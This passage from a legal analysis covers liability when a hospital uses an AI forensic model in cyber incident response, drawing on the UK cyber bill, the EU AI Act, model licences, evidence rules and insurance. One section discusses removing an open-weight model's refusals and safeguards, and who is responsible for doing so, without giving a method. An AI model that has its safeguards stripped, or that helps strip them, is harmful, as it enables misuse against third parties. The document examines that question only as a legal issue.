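The UK bill would also require technology providers, such as data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers, to identify and inform customers an incident has probably harmed. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the higher maximum penalty in the bill as introduced was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

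Under a proposed power, a minister could direct an organisation to take specific steps during a major incident, including temporarily isolating its network, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The hospital's incident lead would then be carrying out the government's decision. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* reports that peers have also discussed making executives personally liable.

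The United States has no single equivalent of NIS2. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments, but the duty begins only when the government's detailed rule takes effect. Hospitals must also notify patients under health privacy law.

In the best-known US case against a security chief, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly of Uber, in 2022 of hiding a data breach from federal investigators. An approver who makes an honest mistake about a server is in a very different position from Sullivan, but might not be if they later edit the log to hide the mistake.

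### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by purpose. One category covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A model that only investigates intrusions should therefore fall outside this category, even if a power company uses it.

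Because the exclusion uses the word "solely," it no longer clearly applies if the power company also lets the agent adjust equipment to prevent a fire, which gives the system a second purpose. The exclusion also appears in a recital, which guides how courts read a law but does not create a rule by itself.

An amendment in force since July makes the exclusion more secure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits safety components to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines that purpose. A hospital that builds its own forensic system is likely to be both its provider and its user, so it should write the purpose down before anyone uses the system for something else.

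A forensic AI system could still be high-risk under other categories, for example if police use it to assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal case, or if an employer uses it to rate its staff's behaviour. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which include many of the state deployments most likely to be sovereign.

The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even for ordinary systems, organisations have a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Training the people who approve containment would be a sensible way to meet it.

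### Open-weight licences

A permissive licence gives the user broad rights but almost no protection. The MIT licence, a common example, provides the material "as is", without warranty, and excludes the publisher's liability for damages. If a model released under such a licence misreads a log, the hospital is unlikely to recover its loss from the publisher. The company that compressed the weights may have added a second licence with its own exclusions.

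Some licences also protect the publisher at the user's expense. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, so if a supplier sued Meta over the hospital's mistake, Meta could ask the hospital to cover its losses. Under the narrower indemnity in the Apache 2.0 licence, a consultancy that offers clients its own warranty on a model must cover claims against the model's contributors that result from that warranty.

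Use restrictions can also affect defenders. Llama 3.1's policy prohibits creating malicious code, and it lists operating critical infrastructure among uses that present a risk of death or injury. Explaining an intruder's script is probably allowed, but rebuilding the exploit to test a patch is less clearly allowed. A lawyer should read the policy before an incident, because analysts are unlikely to read it during one.

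It is unclear how far publishers can enforce these terms. Many licences rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer calculates during training. A publisher could argue that downloading the model also formed a contract, but that argument may depend on whether the user had to accept the terms before downloading it.

### Removing a model's safeguards

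The licence determines whether a user may train away a model's remaining refusals. The MIT licence does not prohibit it, while Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 bans deliberately removing safety measures. A 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License ended the user's rights if they bypassed a guardrail without substituting a suitable one.

The legal position of the person who removes the safeguards is unsettled. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals uses far less, so it generally would not trigger those duties. The threshold concerns duties to regulators and does not determine who is liable for harm.

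The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, may matter more. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Courts have yet to decide whether removing a model's refusals is a substantial modification. Even if it is, the directive lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury or damage to private property, but it doesn't cover companies' lost profits.

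An ordinary negligence claim would require a link between the missing safeguards and the harm. If the model misread a harmless network connection, its lack of restrictions on discussing exploits probably made no difference. The link would be much closer if a thief used the hospital's unrestricted model to write an attack on another company, and a court might then ask why the hospital had not put its own controls in place.

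Sharing the altered model creates a further risk, because in the UK it is an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. A team that keeps the model inside its own perimeter largely avoids this risk.

### A hosted provider's contract

A hosted provider is easier to identify and sue than the publisher of a free download, but a customer may recover little more from it for a wrong finding. Its standard contract usually disclaims the accuracy of the output and caps its liability, often at about a year's fees. A hospital that spends €20,000 a year on a model might recover at most €20,000, however large its loss.

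Large providers often defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. This protection is useful to a publisher or software company, but rarely to a forensic team. Confidentiality promises are more useful to the team, because a customer such as a hospital may have a claim if the provider leaks the hospital's evidence.

The customer can also owe the provider money, as when OpenAI's vetted customers must cover third-party claims. A large bank may negotiate better terms, including a higher liability cap, whereas the provider of a free download does not offer to negotiate. For most organisations, though, the difference in liability is too small to decide between the two arrangements.

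### Machine output in court

The best way to use a model's findings in court is often to present the underlying evidence instead of the model's output. If the model points to a login at 01:50, an analyst can open the log and testify about the login itself. The court then needs proof that the log is authentic, which is a familiar problem. US Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify a copied file, typically by matching its digest with the original's.

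A party presenting the model's own conclusion must prove more. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can authenticate the output by describing the system and showing that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a criticism that the rule confuses whether the output is what the party says it is with whether it is reliable.

Courts normally test reliability through an expert. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including when the expert used AI to reach a conclusion. An expert who ran the model ten times and checked its findings against the firewall's records could explain the method, but one who only read the summary would struggle under cross-examination.

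The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal rules, sees a gap when a system's output is presented without expert testimony. Its example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's standards to the output itself.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 over the Justice Department's opposition, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters thought a rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors and litigants were already presenting AI output without experts. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

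In May 2026, the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only AI and requires notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium scheduled for October to consider whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

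English criminal courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. After the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software helped convict innocent people, the government began reviewing that presumption in 2025. The presumption is poorly suited to language models, because a model can work exactly as designed and still give a wrong answer.

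### Disclosure of prompts and logs

The other side in a lawsuit will probably ask for the prompts, the model's answers and the record of its tool calls. These may show that the model's conclusions changed, or that an analyst typed "find something that justifies the shutdown". Deleting these records once a lawsuit is likely can lead to penalties and would remove the hospital's best evidence that it acted reasonably.

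Legal privilege protects some communications with lawyers and some material prepared for a lawsuit, but it may not protect a forensic model's logs. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without the litigation. A hospital that runs its forensic model in every incident would face the same argument, since it would have produced the logs without a lawsuit.

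Who hosts a model can also affect legal privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York judge found that documents a defendant had made with a hosted chatbot were not privileged, partly because the provider's terms gave him no reason to expect confidentiality. A self-run model avoids that objection. But Heppner had also used the chatbot without his lawyers' direction, a problem that running the model in-house would not have solved.

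### Isolating a supplier by mistake

Suppose a company that supplies the hospital with laboratory chemicals has a direct link to the hospital's network. One night, the hospital's model flags traffic on the link as an intruder's commands, and the incident lead approves cutting the link. Two days later, an analyst finds that the traffic came from the supplier's software updater. The supplier has lost €150,000 in orders and €30,000 of its own stock, which spoiled in a refrigerator at the hospital that the supplier monitored over the link.

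The hospital's liability depends first on its contract. Suppose the contract lets either side suspend the link on "reasonable suspicion" of a security threat and caps damages at €100,000. If the suspicion was reasonable, the hospital may owe nothing for the suspension; otherwise it could owe up to €100,000. If the decision was reasonable but the hospital left the link down for a day after finding the mistake, the supplier could claim for that day.

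No court has settled how much checking makes it reasonable to act on a forensic model's finding. The hospital is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the model. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, though that was a small consumer claim. The hospital's test results could help either side. If they showed that one finding in ten was wrong, the supplier would ask why nobody telephoned before cutting the link.

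Without a contract, the supplier would have to sue for negligence, and what it could recover would depend partly on the type of loss. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), an English court let a factory recover for metal damaged in a power cut and the profit on that metal, but not for other lost production. On that approach, the supplier might recover for the spoiled chemicals but not for the missed orders. Many US states and Germany also restrict claims for purely financial loss, while French law allows them more readily.

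The incident lead is unlikely to pay damages personally. The supplier would normally sue the hospital, which is responsible for its employees' mistakes at work and has more money. NIS2's management duties fall on the board, and the incident lead may not sit on it. An outside consultant who approves containment is more likely to be held liable, because the hospital could bring a claim under their contract. Logging in to the supplier's machines without permission could also be a crime, so anyone in this role should stay on the hospital's side of the link.

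The model's publisher is probably not liable. Its licence excludes claims by the hospital, and the new product liability rules do not cover a company's lost orders. The supplier never agreed to the licence, so it could sue the publisher for negligence, but it would have to show that the publisher owed it a duty of care and that the model, rather than the hospital's decision, caused the loss. Courts have not settled whether the publisher of a free general-purpose model owes such a duty to strangers. If the hospital had used a model whose licence contains an indemnity, even an unsuccessful claim against the publisher could leave the hospital paying the publisher's legal costs.

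### What the insurer may pay

Cyber insurance typically covers the cost of responding to an intrusion and claims by people harmed by a security failure. In this case there may have been only a mistaken response to a suspected failure, and the insurer could refuse the supplier's claim on that ground. The hospital's general liability policy might cover the spoiled chemicals as property damage, but not the lost orders.

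If the cyber policy applies and has a €25,000 excess, the hospital would pay the first €25,000 of a €100,000 claim and the insurer would pay the other €75,000. The insurer can normally pursue whoever else was at fault, but an as-is licence leaves it almost nobody to pursue. It may therefore ask more questions about a self-run model before selling the policy, such as who approves containment and how often the model is wrong.

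AI exclusions add to the uncertainty about insurance cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Courts have had little time to interpret them. A typical dispute would be over whether the supplier's loss arose from the model's finding or from the incident lead's decision to act on it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists cyber insurance among the exposures raised by the Hugging Face incident.

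Before an incident, the hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a mistaken containment based on AI advice. It should also know the policy's conditions. Many insurers require prompt notice and forbid the customer to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. An incident lead who calls the supplier to apologise should therefore restore the link and explain what happened, but not offer compensation until the insurer agrees.
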